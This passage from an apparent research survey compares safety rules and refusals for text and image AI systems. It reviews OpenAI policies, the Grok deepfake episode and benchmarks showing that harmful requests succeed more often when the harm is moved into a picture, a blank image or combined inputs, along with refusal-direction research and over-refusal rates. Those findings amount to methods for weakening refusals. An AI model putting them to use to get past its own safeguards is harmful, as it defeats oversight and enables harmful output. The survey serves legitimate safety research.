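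This affects how much of a request a model can safely fulfil. A chat model can explain in general terms how explosives work and leave out the quantities, which may bring *q*₁ back down to about *q*₀. Leaving details out of the fake nude helps only if the model omits the nudity or the classmate's identity, which leaves little of the request.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gives a related reason in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She describes images as "visceral" and says they cross language barriers in a way that text doesn't. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Jang didn't conclude that all image rules should be strict. She was defending a launch policy that was more permissive than the previous one.

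Both text and images can do harm either by existing, as a slur or a defamatory story does, or by instructing, as a diagram can. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company tried to get the model to draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be of some help. OpenAI responded with an image-specific version of its biological safety policy, so it has a separate rule for images even for harm by instruction, where one might expect a single rule to be enough.

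The difference is clearest when the user supplies the material. The Model Spec lets a model translate, summarise or reformat sensitive text that the user has pasted in, because the user already has it and the extra risk is small. In one of its examples, the model should turn a PDF of an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. The model should also assume that the user has the right to share the material. For images, OpenAI is more cautious about photographs that users upload than about pictures the model generates from scratch. In March 2025 GPT-4o could generate a photorealistic child from a description, subject to the other rules, but OpenAI did not allow it to edit an uploaded photograph of one.

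A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to an edit, and OpenAI's consent rule applies to the user. A user can therefore break that rule with a picture that the model had no reason to refuse.

### From hard refusals to safe completions

In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to *safe completion*, in which the model withholds the harmful part and helps with the rest. For example, if someone asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the model should write the advertisement without the exclusion and explain why it left that out. If someone asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, it should decline to give instructions but can describe how engineers approach remote activation in safe domains. The Model Spec still recommends a *hard refusal*, in which the model declines the request and stops, when someone asks for help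 multiplying a dangerous pathogen, because the intent is plainly malicious.

In the threshold model from earlier, safe completion adds a middle response for requests near the cut-off. When the system can't tell a student from an attacker, it no longer has to choose between refusing and helping fully, so both mistakes are less serious even if it is no better at telling the two apart. Safe completion also makes refusal rates a worse guide to safety, since a model can refuse less often without giving away anything more.

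A sanitised image can be the direct equivalent of a safe text response. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, and OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, an approach it calls "Safe Completions". On prompts meant to elicit forbidden images, 22.0% of the instant mode's images broke OpenAI's policy before filtering, compared with 6.7% of the thinking mode's. The comparison is fairly good because both modes received the same prompts, though they also differ in their use of reasoning and tools.

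The two still differ somewhat for the user, though. In the roommate example, the user can read in the reply what the model has left out. A picture on its own carries no such notice, so the user may not realise that the system has changed the request. OpenAI was already changing image requests in this way in 2023, well before it adopted safe completions for text. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives an example in which the system changed a request for LeBron James as a jockey to "a professional basketball player as a jockey". A softened picture may also keep the harmful point of the request, as Ma and colleagues found with some of Nano Banana Pro's pictures.

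Some subjects also lend themselves to softening much more than others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, breaks down the results of another set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 90.4% of the political prompts and 83.1% of those about violence ended in a safe picture. Among sexual prompts, only 10.4% did, and the system blocked 89.1%. (The safe pictures include any that would have been harmless without special training, so these are not pure rates of sanitising.)

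Text and image systems therefore respond differently here even though the written rule is the same. For a request for an explicit story about two people on a train, the Model Spec recommends a story that is "non-graphic but still steamy". A person who asks for an explicit picture of the same scene will probably get no image. Both responses comply with the rule, but the second is much less helpful, and an evaluator who counted only refusals would conclude that the image system had a stricter policy on sex.

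### Public figures, from DALL·E 3 to Images 2.5

OpenAI's rules for pictures have also changed over time, most of all for public figures. With DALL·E 3 in October 2023, the company tried to prevent all pictures of public figures, even innocent ones. ChatGPT removed names from requests, a blocklist caught others, and a classifier checked the finished images for famous faces. OpenAI tested 500 prompts from early users that were highly likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image system refused 29.0%, and about 0.7% produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without one, so removing the public figure was already about as common as either kind of refusal.

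In March 2025 OpenAI reversed the default and let GPT-4o draw adult public figures, subject to other content rules such as those on violence, hateful imagery and erotic content. Those who objected could opt out. Photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18 remained off limits. Jang explains that OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for special protection. The company continued to refuse requests to imitate living artists.

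The opt-out puts the burden on the person depicted, and this caused problems with video. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video generator, Sora, after his estate complained about disrespectful clips. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged a free-speech case for depicting historical figures but said the people depicted and their families should have the final say.

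By 2026 OpenAI was giving more weight to deception. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 both warn that greater realism could allow more convincing political or sexual deepfakes, and both treat these as violations. Neither card mentions the opt-out. The usage policies that took effect in November 2026 prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which seems to allow an obvious cartoon of a president but not a faked news photograph.

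The correct response to the LeBron James request depends on the date. In 2023, OpenAI's system followed the rule when it replaced him with an anonymous player. Under the 2025 rule, the same substitution would be a mistake unless he had opted out. A test that judged both systems by one fixed list of forbidden requests would report this policy change as a change in safety.

### Grok and sexualised pictures of real people

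The dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok in early 2026 involved reports of illegal images as well as an ambiguous rule. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, users flooded the social network X with Grok's "undressing" images of people, some of them minors, and Elon Musk and xAI faced threats of legal action. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that Grok had generated illegal child sexual abuse material when prompted. After a safety patch, users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent.

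Neither report describes xAI's written rules at the time, so we can't tell from them whether those rules were looser for images than for text. This hardly matters for the images of minors, which were illegal whatever xAI's policy was. xAI either failed to enforce a rule against them or lacked a rule it needed.

It is less clear whether the rule or its enforcement was at fault for the images of adults. The patch suggests that by then xAI wanted to stop at least some of them, and if it covered the images that users went on making, enforcement failed. But xAI may have aimed the patch at a narrower set, in which case the rule was partly at fault. The product setting probably made the harm worse too, because harm by depiction grows with the audience and these pictures were spreading on a large social network. A test of the image model alone would miss that, since a picture would get the same score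 however many people saw it.

The episode also affected policy at OpenAI. Axios reported that it had alarmed the company's investors before OpenAI dropped its adult mode. OpenAI was separately worried about minors getting access, because ChatGPT's age-prediction system was wrong more than 10% of the time.

### Scoring each system against its own rule

A fair way to tell a policy difference from a failure is to judge each system by the rule that its own developer had in force on the day of the test. Take a set of matched requests for text and for pictures. For each system, let *A* be the share that its rule allows and *C* the share that it carries out. Then

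*C*(image) − *C*(text) = [*A*(image) − *A*(text)] + [*C*(image) − *A*(image)] − [*C*(text) − *A*(text)]

The first bracket on the right is the difference in policy. The other two give each system's net error, which is its under-refusals minus its over-refusals, as a share of all requests.

Suppose that out of 100 requests the text rule allows 60 and the image rule allows 50, while the chat model carries out 55 and the image model 62. The image rule is stricter, but someone who looked only at behaviour would infer that it is looser, because the image model carries out more requests. The image model carries out 12 more requests than the 50 its rule allows. That surplus could be 12 under-refusals, or 30 under-refusals and 18 over-refusals, so an evaluator should report the two separately. Sanitising the output follows the rule if the request was forbidden, but is closer to over-refusal if the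 request was permitted.

OpenAI applied this kind of test to GPT-4o's image generation, measuring unsafe outputs and unjustified refusals against its own policies. On prompts from outside testers, with every safeguard switched on, the system scored 0.971 for avoiding unsafe outputs and 0.856 for avoiding unjustified refusals, so it made both kinds of error by OpenAI's own standard.

Outsiders would find the test harder to run because the public rules are incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that the published Model Spec may leave out details. When it tested Images 2.5, it included religious satire in a miscellaneous category of things to protect against, but its usage policies don't mention religious satire. An outsider would probably have scored a refusal to draw it as a mistake. Phrases such as "in certain contexts" are also open to interpretation.

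Ma and colleagues tested Nano Banana Pro against China's rules on generative AI rather than Google's, so some of the pictures they counted as harmful may have been acceptable to Google. The result is fairer to Seedream 4.5, whose developer is Chinese, but it can't show which of the two models follows its own policy better.

Gemini 2.5's gap on UniSAFE is also in doubt, because it was small enough that the choice of risk categories could explain it. Only the image tests include a category for likenesses and copyrighted material, which Google's six listed policies don't mention.

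GPT-5's gap is harder to explain away, because the choice of categories can't account for all of it. OpenAI's tolerance of fictional violence might account for some of the rest, since Lee and colleagues scored outputs by their own definitions, not OpenAI's. But they kept only clearly harmful scenarios, so OpenAI's rules probably also forbid most of the pictures they counted against GPT-5.

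## Why do harmful requests succeed more often when part of the request is an image?

A vision-language model often refuses a harmful request written entirely in text but answers the same request when part of it is an image. Differences in the written rules can't easily explain this, because the same model produces text under the same rules in both cases.

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set that contains each request in two versions. One version is plain text, and the other puts the harmful element in a picture that the text refers to.

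| Model | Refused as text | Refused as text with an image | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

The first four models are open, and their average refusal rate fell by more than half, from 57.5% to 25.9%. Zhang and colleagues report this drop as 31.61%, but it is a difference in percentage points. The share of harmful requests that GPT-5.4-mini did not refuse rose from 17% to 43%.

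The AI judge defined refusal broadly, to include cautions, redirections and answers that only described the picture. If anything, this makes the drop in refusals look smaller than it would under a stricter definition.

Other tests have found no such drop. On UniSAFE, Gemini 2.5 gave harmful answers less often when the request came as an image than when it came as text, and Qwen2.5-VL's rates were nearly the same for both. UniSAFE counts harmful answers rather than failures to refuse, which may explain some of the disagreement. Which part of the request the picture replaces also matters.

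### Did the models understand the pictures?

A model may comply with a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harmful element in the picture. Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to rule out this explanation.

In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compared the two versions of each request and judged that 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs, respectively, had the same intent. But they received only the text part of the image version, so when the harmful element was left to the picture, they could not confirm it was there. Their instructions also told them that one prompt was meant to be the counterpart of the other. Even a perfect score would only establish that the two versions mean the same thing, not whether the tested models understood both.

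In the second, better check, GPT-5.4-mini compared the answers that weren't refusals with the original written request. On average across the four open models, 61.43% of these answers fully addressed the request, 31.00% partly addressed it and 7.07% were off-topic. Zhang and colleagues add the first two figures and conclude that the models recognised the intent in 92.43% of cases.

That total is generous because a "partial" answer can be "related but incomplete content", which a model could write after recognising only the topic. Of LLaVA-NeXT's answers, 68.75% were of this kind. The percentages also seem to come from a sample, since Qwen2.5-VL's are consistent with a total of 86 answers, though it failed to refuse about 488 requests. The check doesn't cover GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash.

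The full answers alone still support much of the conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL failed to refuse 50.2% of the image requests and fully answered 69.8% of those, so it fully answered about 35% of all image requests. It failed to refuse only 18% of the text requests, so even if it fully answered all of those, the image version raised the rate of full answers by at least 17 points. The same calculation gives a minimum increase of 17 points for Llama 3.2 Vision and 12 for LLaVA-1.5, but no minimum for LLaVA-NeXT. Assuming the sample is representative, three of the four models understood many of these pictures and did what the requests asked.

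### Adding a picture, or moving the harm into it

The image version in this experiment adds a picture to the text version and removes the harmful words from its text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* separates these two changes with a factorial experiment, which varies text and picture independently. It covers ten open models and 472 harmful requests. Each request appears with eight picture conditions, including no picture and a blank one, and three kinds of text: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless request, and a neutral question about the picture. GPT-4o judged which answers were refusals.

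This table averages the published refusal rates over the ten models.

| Text | Picture | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 92.6% |
| Harmful request | Harmful scene | 90.9% |
| Neutral question | The harmful request in writing | 87.5% |
| Neutral question | Harmful scene | 65.3% |

Refusal depends mostly on the text. Adding a harmful scene to a harmful written request lowered the refusal rate by less than two percentage points on average, and five of the ten models refused more than 90% of harmful written requests regardless of the image. When the text was an unrelated harmless request, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time, even with a harmful scene attached.

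Refusal rates fall most, by 27 points, when the scene in the image is the only sign of harm. They fall by only about five points when the request is written out in the image. The loss of explicit words therefore seems to matter more than the image format. The effect also varies widely between models. When a neutral question accompanied a harmful scene, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4%.

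Ambiguity may explain some of the 27-point drop in the refusal rate. In a written request, the user states what they want, but a pictured scene can suggest several activities, some of which may be harmless. The experiment also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This filter raises the text-only refusal rate, so some of the drop would probably appear even if images had no effect.

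This experiment helps explain Zhang and colleagues' larger drop for Qwen2.5-VL. The model still refused 76.9% of the time when a harmful scene accompanied the full written request, but only 62.1% when the scene alone conveyed the harm. The added scene had some influence of its own, since the model mentioned the picture before complying in about half of the cases where the scene turned a refusal into an answer.

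### Two generations of Qwen

By contrast, Qwen3-VL-2B, from the next generation of the same family, refused more of the harmful written requests when they came with any kind of picture. A blank picture raised its refusal rate by ten points and an ordinary photograph by almost 14. The filter on the requests biases the results towards a fall in refusals, so it is unlikely to explain this rise.

Adding an image to a harmful request can make the older model too permissive and the newer one stricter. The rates for harmless requests show the drawback of the extra strictness.

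| Model | Picture | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 90.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Harmful scene | 76.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 85.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Ordinary photograph | 99.3% | 37.1% |

The threshold model from earlier gives a rough interpretation of these numbers. With an ordinary photograph, Qwen3-VL-2B's threshold *c* falls from 1.55 to 0.33, while the separation *d* between harmful and harmless requests hardly changes (2.6 and 2.8), so the model refuses both kinds more readily. With a harmful scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's separation falls from 3.1 to 1.6. It complies with more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones, so the scene doesn't simply make it more permissive.

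The two models also differ in size: the older has about 7 billion parameters and the newer about 2 billion. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is closer in size to the older model, refused 97.0% of harmful requests without a picture and 98.1% with a harmful scene. Its refusal rate was already too high to rise much, so the picture's opposite effects on the two models may have as much to do with size as with generation.

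### When neither half is harmful

In some requests, the picture and the text each carry little risk alone but a high risk together. A photograph might show two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed, while the text asks how to combine them for a better shine. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,087 pairs like this.

Most models handled these pairs badly. Qwen3-VL-8B did best, responding safely to 70.3% of them, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 66.6%. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 scored 62.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 46.4%. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed widely between tasks, at 82.9% for spotting hazards behind innocent-looking questions but only 40.5% for withholding help that would enable someone to do harm.

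The pictures seem to explain only part of these results. Liu and colleagues also had a Gemini model rewrite each pair as a single sentence of text, and the scores improved only modestly. Of the 13 models in this comparison, 12 did worse with the picture than with the rewrite, and the average difference across all 13 was 6.8 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 53.6% of the pairs with pictures and on about 44% of them as text. Qwen3-VL-8B's two scores were almost identical.

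Even this modest gap probably overstates the effect of the image, because the rewrite also combines the two halves of the request, which may be the hardest part of the task. Most failures in this case seem to happen because the model has difficulty recognising an unstated risk, so better image handling would fix only some of them.

CSR-Bench also includes 296 harmless pairs with alarming words or images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 87.0% of these normally, while the newer, similarly sized Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 63.1%, the lowest score of all 16 models. In the threshold model, Qwen3-VL-8B has a much lower threshold than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.33 against 1.13) but no better separation (0.9 against 1.0). Its first place on the unsafe pairs therefore comes more from refusing readily than from being better at telling unsafe pairs from harmless ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.4% of the harmless pairs normally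 and has a separation of about 1.9.

### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

A safety test with images may not test whether the model uses them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, describe a flaw they call *visual leakage*, in which the text repeats the harmful content of the picture. If a photograph shows forged identity papers and the text asks how to forge an identity, a model can refuse correctly from the text alone. Formally, a harmful pair leaks when a judge *J* reaches the same verdict with and without the image:

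*J*(*T*, *I*) = *J*(*T*) = unsafe

Hu and colleagues applied this definition to four public test sets, using a safety classifier as the judge. In one of them, SafeBench, the classifier flagged 54.80% of the pairs as harmful, and 54.40% as harmful both as pairs and from the text alone. The two figures differed by less than one percentage point in all four sets.

These figures alone are weak evidence, because a classifier that largely ignored pictures would give the same result. This classifier flagged only 31% of the pairs in another set, so it may well have missed cases where the picture mattered.

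A training experiment by Hu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples, and its safe rate on SafeBench rose from 50.61% to 96.40%. Among the methods that preserved the model's general abilities, the best result from training on both images and text was within a few points of that. On VLSBench, which they built from 2,241 image-text pairs to avoid leakage, text-only training raised the safe rate from 6.60% to only 13.99%, while the best training with images reached 35.47%.

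Text-only training isn't always so ineffective. Qwen2-VL-7B went from 13.77% to 67.42% on VLSBench with written examples alone, compared with 78.39% after training that included images. A more capable model may be better at applying what it has learned from text to pictures. (The benchmark's scores for commercial models, such as 21.43% for GPT-4o and 49.78% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 models and say little about current ones.)

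On a sample of 200 image-text pairs from VLSBench, replacing the images with written captions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's safe rate from 16.0% to 22.5% but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 17.0% to 11.5%.

Leakage tends to hide differences between modalities because the harmful words stay in the text, where refusals are most reliable. In the factorial experiment, the condition that pairs a harmful written request with a harmful scene also keeps the harmful words in the text by design, and the scene lowered refusals by less than two points in that condition. A developer who reports equal scores for text and images on a leaky test may therefore have measured the same text-based refusals twice.

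### Speech and combined inputs

Speech is a useful comparison because it changes the format of a request but keeps the words. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 1,400 harmful requests, both as text and in a synthetic voice. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal tended to give more toxic answers to speech, while Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio tended to give more toxic answers to text. Aloufi and colleagues describe the differences as "not too high".

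Toxicity here means abusive or hateful language, so polite instructions for a crime can be harmful without being toxic. On a separate measure, safety fell by about 22% for Phi-4 and about 31% for Qwen2-Audio when requests were spoken instead of written. So Qwen2-Audio's answers to speech were less toxic but apparently less safe. These results are tentative because the AI judge agreed with a human researcher on only 68% of the safety labels in a small check.

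Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, tested combinations of inputs more broadly. They put 972 harmful requests into 24 forms using text, images, video and sound, and gave them to 11 models. To avoid mistaking incomprehension for safety, they first had each model describe the input, and counted only the cases it had understood:

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood inputs / understood inputs

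The table shows this rate for the four Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. A single input is text, an image, a video or sound. Two-input requests pair text with an image, a video or sound, and the last column covers requests that combine text, sound and either an image or a video.

| Model | Single input | Two inputs | Text, sound and image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.83% | 19.76% | 27.54% |
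| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.87% | 20.53% | 28.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.25% | 9.34% | 11.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.92% | 25.63% | 36.78% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.23% | 21.45% | 24.18% |

All five did worse as the number of inputs grew, even though none of these requests used an adversarial attack. The comparison is imperfect because a model may understand different requests in different forms, and the requests it understands in a complicated form may not be typical. Pan and colleagues also publish a summary safety score, but the score for Gemini 3 Pro's combined inputs is about 0.1 higher than their formula gives, so the attack success rates are a better guide.

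The decline in safety varies greatly within the Gemini family. From single inputs to the fullest combination, the success rate of harmful requests rose by only four percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but by almost 21 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The least safe form of request doesn't always include an image. Of all 24 forms, both Gemini 2.5 models had their lowest safety scores on text with speech, where harmful requests succeeded 16.83% of the time with Pro and 50.83% with Flash.

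## What changes inside the model when it sees an image?

Researchers have offered two main explanations for why an image can weaken a vision-language model's refusals. The forgetting explanation is that visual instruction tuning, which teaches the backbone to answer questions about images, overwrites some of its safety training. The shift explanation is that the safety training survives, but an image moves the model's internal state to a region where that training works less well.

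If a model has forgotten its safety training, it should be less safe than its original backbone even when it receives only text, whereas a shift in its internal representations caused by images should change its behaviour only when an image is present. There is evidence for both explanations, but forgetting alone can't explain a gap between text and image requests within one model, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of request.

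### Does visual training erase safety training?

The forgetting account dates from *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024), which compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built on (their backbones). The pairs were LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 and InternLM2-Chat 7B. The team asked 40 questions on prohibited subjects, both plainly and with four published jailbreak prompts (texts meant to talk a model out of refusing), and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. Every vision-language model gave harmful answers more often than its backbone. LLaVA's rate was 27.5 percentage points above Vicuna's with the jailbreak prompts and 6 points above it on the 40 plain questions, where 6 points is only two or three answers.

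The experiment can't isolate forgetting because the vision-language models always received an image, either a related photograph or a blank picture meant to simulate a text-only request. Even a blank picture can change whether a model refuses, so the extra harmful answers could come from the altered weights or from the image.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat 7B to process images, then tested it on text alone. They first removed unsafe text and images from the training data so that the model couldn't learn bad behaviour from examples. Its average attack success rate on two text benchmarks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of that average comes from WildJailbreak, which uses disguised requests. On SorryBench, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

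This is evidence of forgetting, but the model seems to have lost mainly its readiness to refuse. It refused 68% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process), before visual training and 19.6% afterwards. In the threshold model from earlier, the threshold *c* rises from −0.47 to 0.86, while the separation *d* between harmful and harmless requests barely changes, from 0.79 to 0.75. With SorryBench's rates in place of the average, *d* even rises, from 1.0 to 1.5. These figures are rough because the harmful and harmless questions come from different test sets and a harmful request can also get a harmless answer. But they suggest that the model could still tell harmful from harmless requests about as well as before.

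Lee, Kim and colleagues also compared the model's layers before and after visual training. They found substantial changes in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to safety. General helpfulness on text hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the training damaged all of the model's abilities.

Other studies have found much less forgetting. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites two in which the tuned backbone was almost as safe as the original. LLaMA-2 Chat was unusually cautious, so it may have had more caution to lose.

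### The same weights, with and without a picture

A cleaner way to test for a shift is to keep the weights fixed and change only the input. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need to answer the request. The table shows the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated unsafe.

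| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Request and a caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Request and the picture | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Request and a blank picture | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Request and the picture with added noise | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |

Forgetting can't explain the jump in LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 1.91% to 61.53%, since the model had already been through visual training in both cases. The picture's content can't explain it either, because a blank picture had nearly the same effect. The gap was smaller on a second set of 330 jailbreak prompts, where the model's unsafe rate was 12.73% for the prompt alone and 21.52% with a picture.

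Liu, Shang and colleagues then looked at the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They plotted the last input token's activation, which should reflect the whole request, in two dimensions. Inputs with a picture formed a separate cluster from inputs without one.

A separate cluster is weak evidence, because any model that uses pictures has to represent them somehow. The team got stronger evidence by estimating how a meaningless picture changed the activations and reversing that change while the model was running. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.53% to 3.15% without retraining, so the ability to refuse these requests must still have been in the weights.

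### How far apart are images and text?

The *modality gap* is the systematic distance between a model's internal representations of images and of text with the same meaning. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, asked whether models with a larger gap are less safe. They measured it with the Modality Integration Rate, or MIR:

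MIR = log Σₖ FID(*V*ₖ, *T*ₖ)

*V*ₖ and *T*ₖ are the image and text vectors at layer *k*, after rescaling and the removal of outliers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two clouds of points. It adds the squared distance between their centres to a term for the difference in their spread:

FID = ‖*m*ᵥ − *m*ₜ‖² + Tr(*C*ᵥ + *C*ₜ − 2(*C*ᵥ*C*ₜ)^½)

Here *m*ᵥ and *m*ₜ are the two means, *C*ᵥ and *C*ₜ are the covariance matrices, which describe the spread, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If every image vector were a text vector plus the same offset, only the first term would be above zero.

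MIR after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers to 750 harmful prompts with pictures. MIR before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.78 with the same unsafe rate and 0.93 with MIR after fine-tuning. However, Yang and colleagues refer to only five models and name four. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the two correlations with the unsafe rate could easily be due to chance.

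In the pretraining stage that Yang and colleagues describe, developers train only the connector between the image encoder and the backbone, and keep the backbone's weights frozen. A gap at the end of this stage can't result from forgetting, because the backbone hasn't changed yet. Yang and colleagues also retrained models with a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors, which lowered the unsafe rate by up to 16.3%. That is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across a few models.

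MIR measures only how far apart images and text are. A large gap might not affect refusals if it lay in a direction the model doesn't use to decide whether to refuse.

### The refusal direction

Suppose researchers give a model many harmful requests that it refuses and many harmless ones that it answers, and average the activations for each group at one layer. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

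*r* = (*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₛ) / ‖*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₛ‖

where *μ*ₕ is the mean activation for harmful requests and *μ*ₛ the mean for harmless (safe) ones. A request with activation *a* then has a refusal score, which is its projection onto that direction:

refusal score = *a* · *r*

In earlier work on language models, suppressing this direction made the models stop refusing, so it helps cause refusal. It can serve as a rough version of the harm score in the threshold model.

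Now suppose that a picture adds the same vector *o* to every activation. The new score is

(*a* + *o*) · *r* = *a* · *r* + *o* · *r*

The image therefore adds the constant *o* · *r* to every score. If *o* is at right angles to the refusal direction *r*, the constant is zero and the refusals don't change, however large the modality gap is. Otherwise, every request looks safer if *o* points partly away from refusal, and more harmful if it points partly towards it.

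In this example with invented numbers, the model refuses requests that score above 2. As text, a harmful request scores 3 and a harmless one scores 0.5, so the model handles both correctly.

| Offset from the picture | Harmful request | Harmless request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | Both correct |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | The model answers the harmful request |
| +2 | 5 | 2.5 | The model refuses the harmless request |

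No single offset can produce both errors in this example, because the model lets the harmful request through only if the offset is −1 or lower and refuses the harmless one only if the offset is above +1.5. Across a large set of requests, a constant offset has the same effect as moving the threshold. If a picture raises both error rates, it must therefore have made the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more.

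In the earlier comparison of two Qwen models, an ordinary photograph made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter with both kinds of request, which fits a constant positive offset. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made more of both errors when shown a harmful scene, so a constant offset can't explain its behaviour.

Separation could get worse even if the model represents harm as well as before, because each picture may shift the scores by a different amount. If the scores for each kind of request have variance 1 and the pictures add a random offset with variance *τ*², unrelated to harm, the separation falls from *d* to *d*/√(1 + *τ*²). With *d* = 2 and *τ* = 1, it falls to 1.41, and each of the two error rates at the balanced threshold rises from 15.9% to 24.0%.

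A single refusal score is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found that the directions differed. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, so a single direction may still be a fair approximation for overall refusal rates. It could miss the effect of an image that weakens refusals on only one subject.

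### Which way do pictures push?

Zou and colleagues found that images shift a model's activations towards "safe". They studied two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and made a text version of each image request by replacing the image with a caption. They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a request is harmful.

Probes trained on text to tell harmful requests from harmless ones were right about 90% of the time on text in the middle layers. On requests with pictures, the same probes classed about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. The cosine similarity between the change caused by the picture and the direction from harmful to harmless text was above 0.7 for harmful requests that succeeded and below 0.2 for those that failed. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are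 the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

A constant offset explains only part of this. If the text probe made false alarms and misses equally often, its 90% accuracy implies a separation of about 2.6. An offset that lowered false alarms from 10% to 5% would make it miss about 18% of harmful requests. The actual figure was about 70%, so the separation must also have fallen, to about 1.1 by the same calculation.

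Retraining the probes supports this conclusion. A probe trained on requests with pictures can learn to correct for any constant offset, yet these probes were right only about 65% of the time. However, the captions may have made the text versions too easy. A model wrote the captions after reading the request, so they could name a hazard that the picture only showed.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a shift in the opposite direction in newer models. They computed refusal directions from text alone for Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images. When they amplified each activation's component along the text direction, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers. A direction learned from text therefore carries some information about harmful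 images, which is hard to explain if visual training has erased the safety training.

But amplifying that component also made the models refuse many safe images. Amplifying it at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of them. Activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly in the refusal direction, so the amplification pushed both towards refusal. The intervention caused this over-refusal, so it doesn't show that the unmodified models refuse safe images.

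D'Incà and colleagues measured how well the direction separates unsafe images from safe ones by taking the average cosine similarity for each group and subtracting the safe average from the unsafe one. The difference was close to zero at first, but rose after they subtracted the average activation for plain, randomly coloured images, which removes what pictures have in common.

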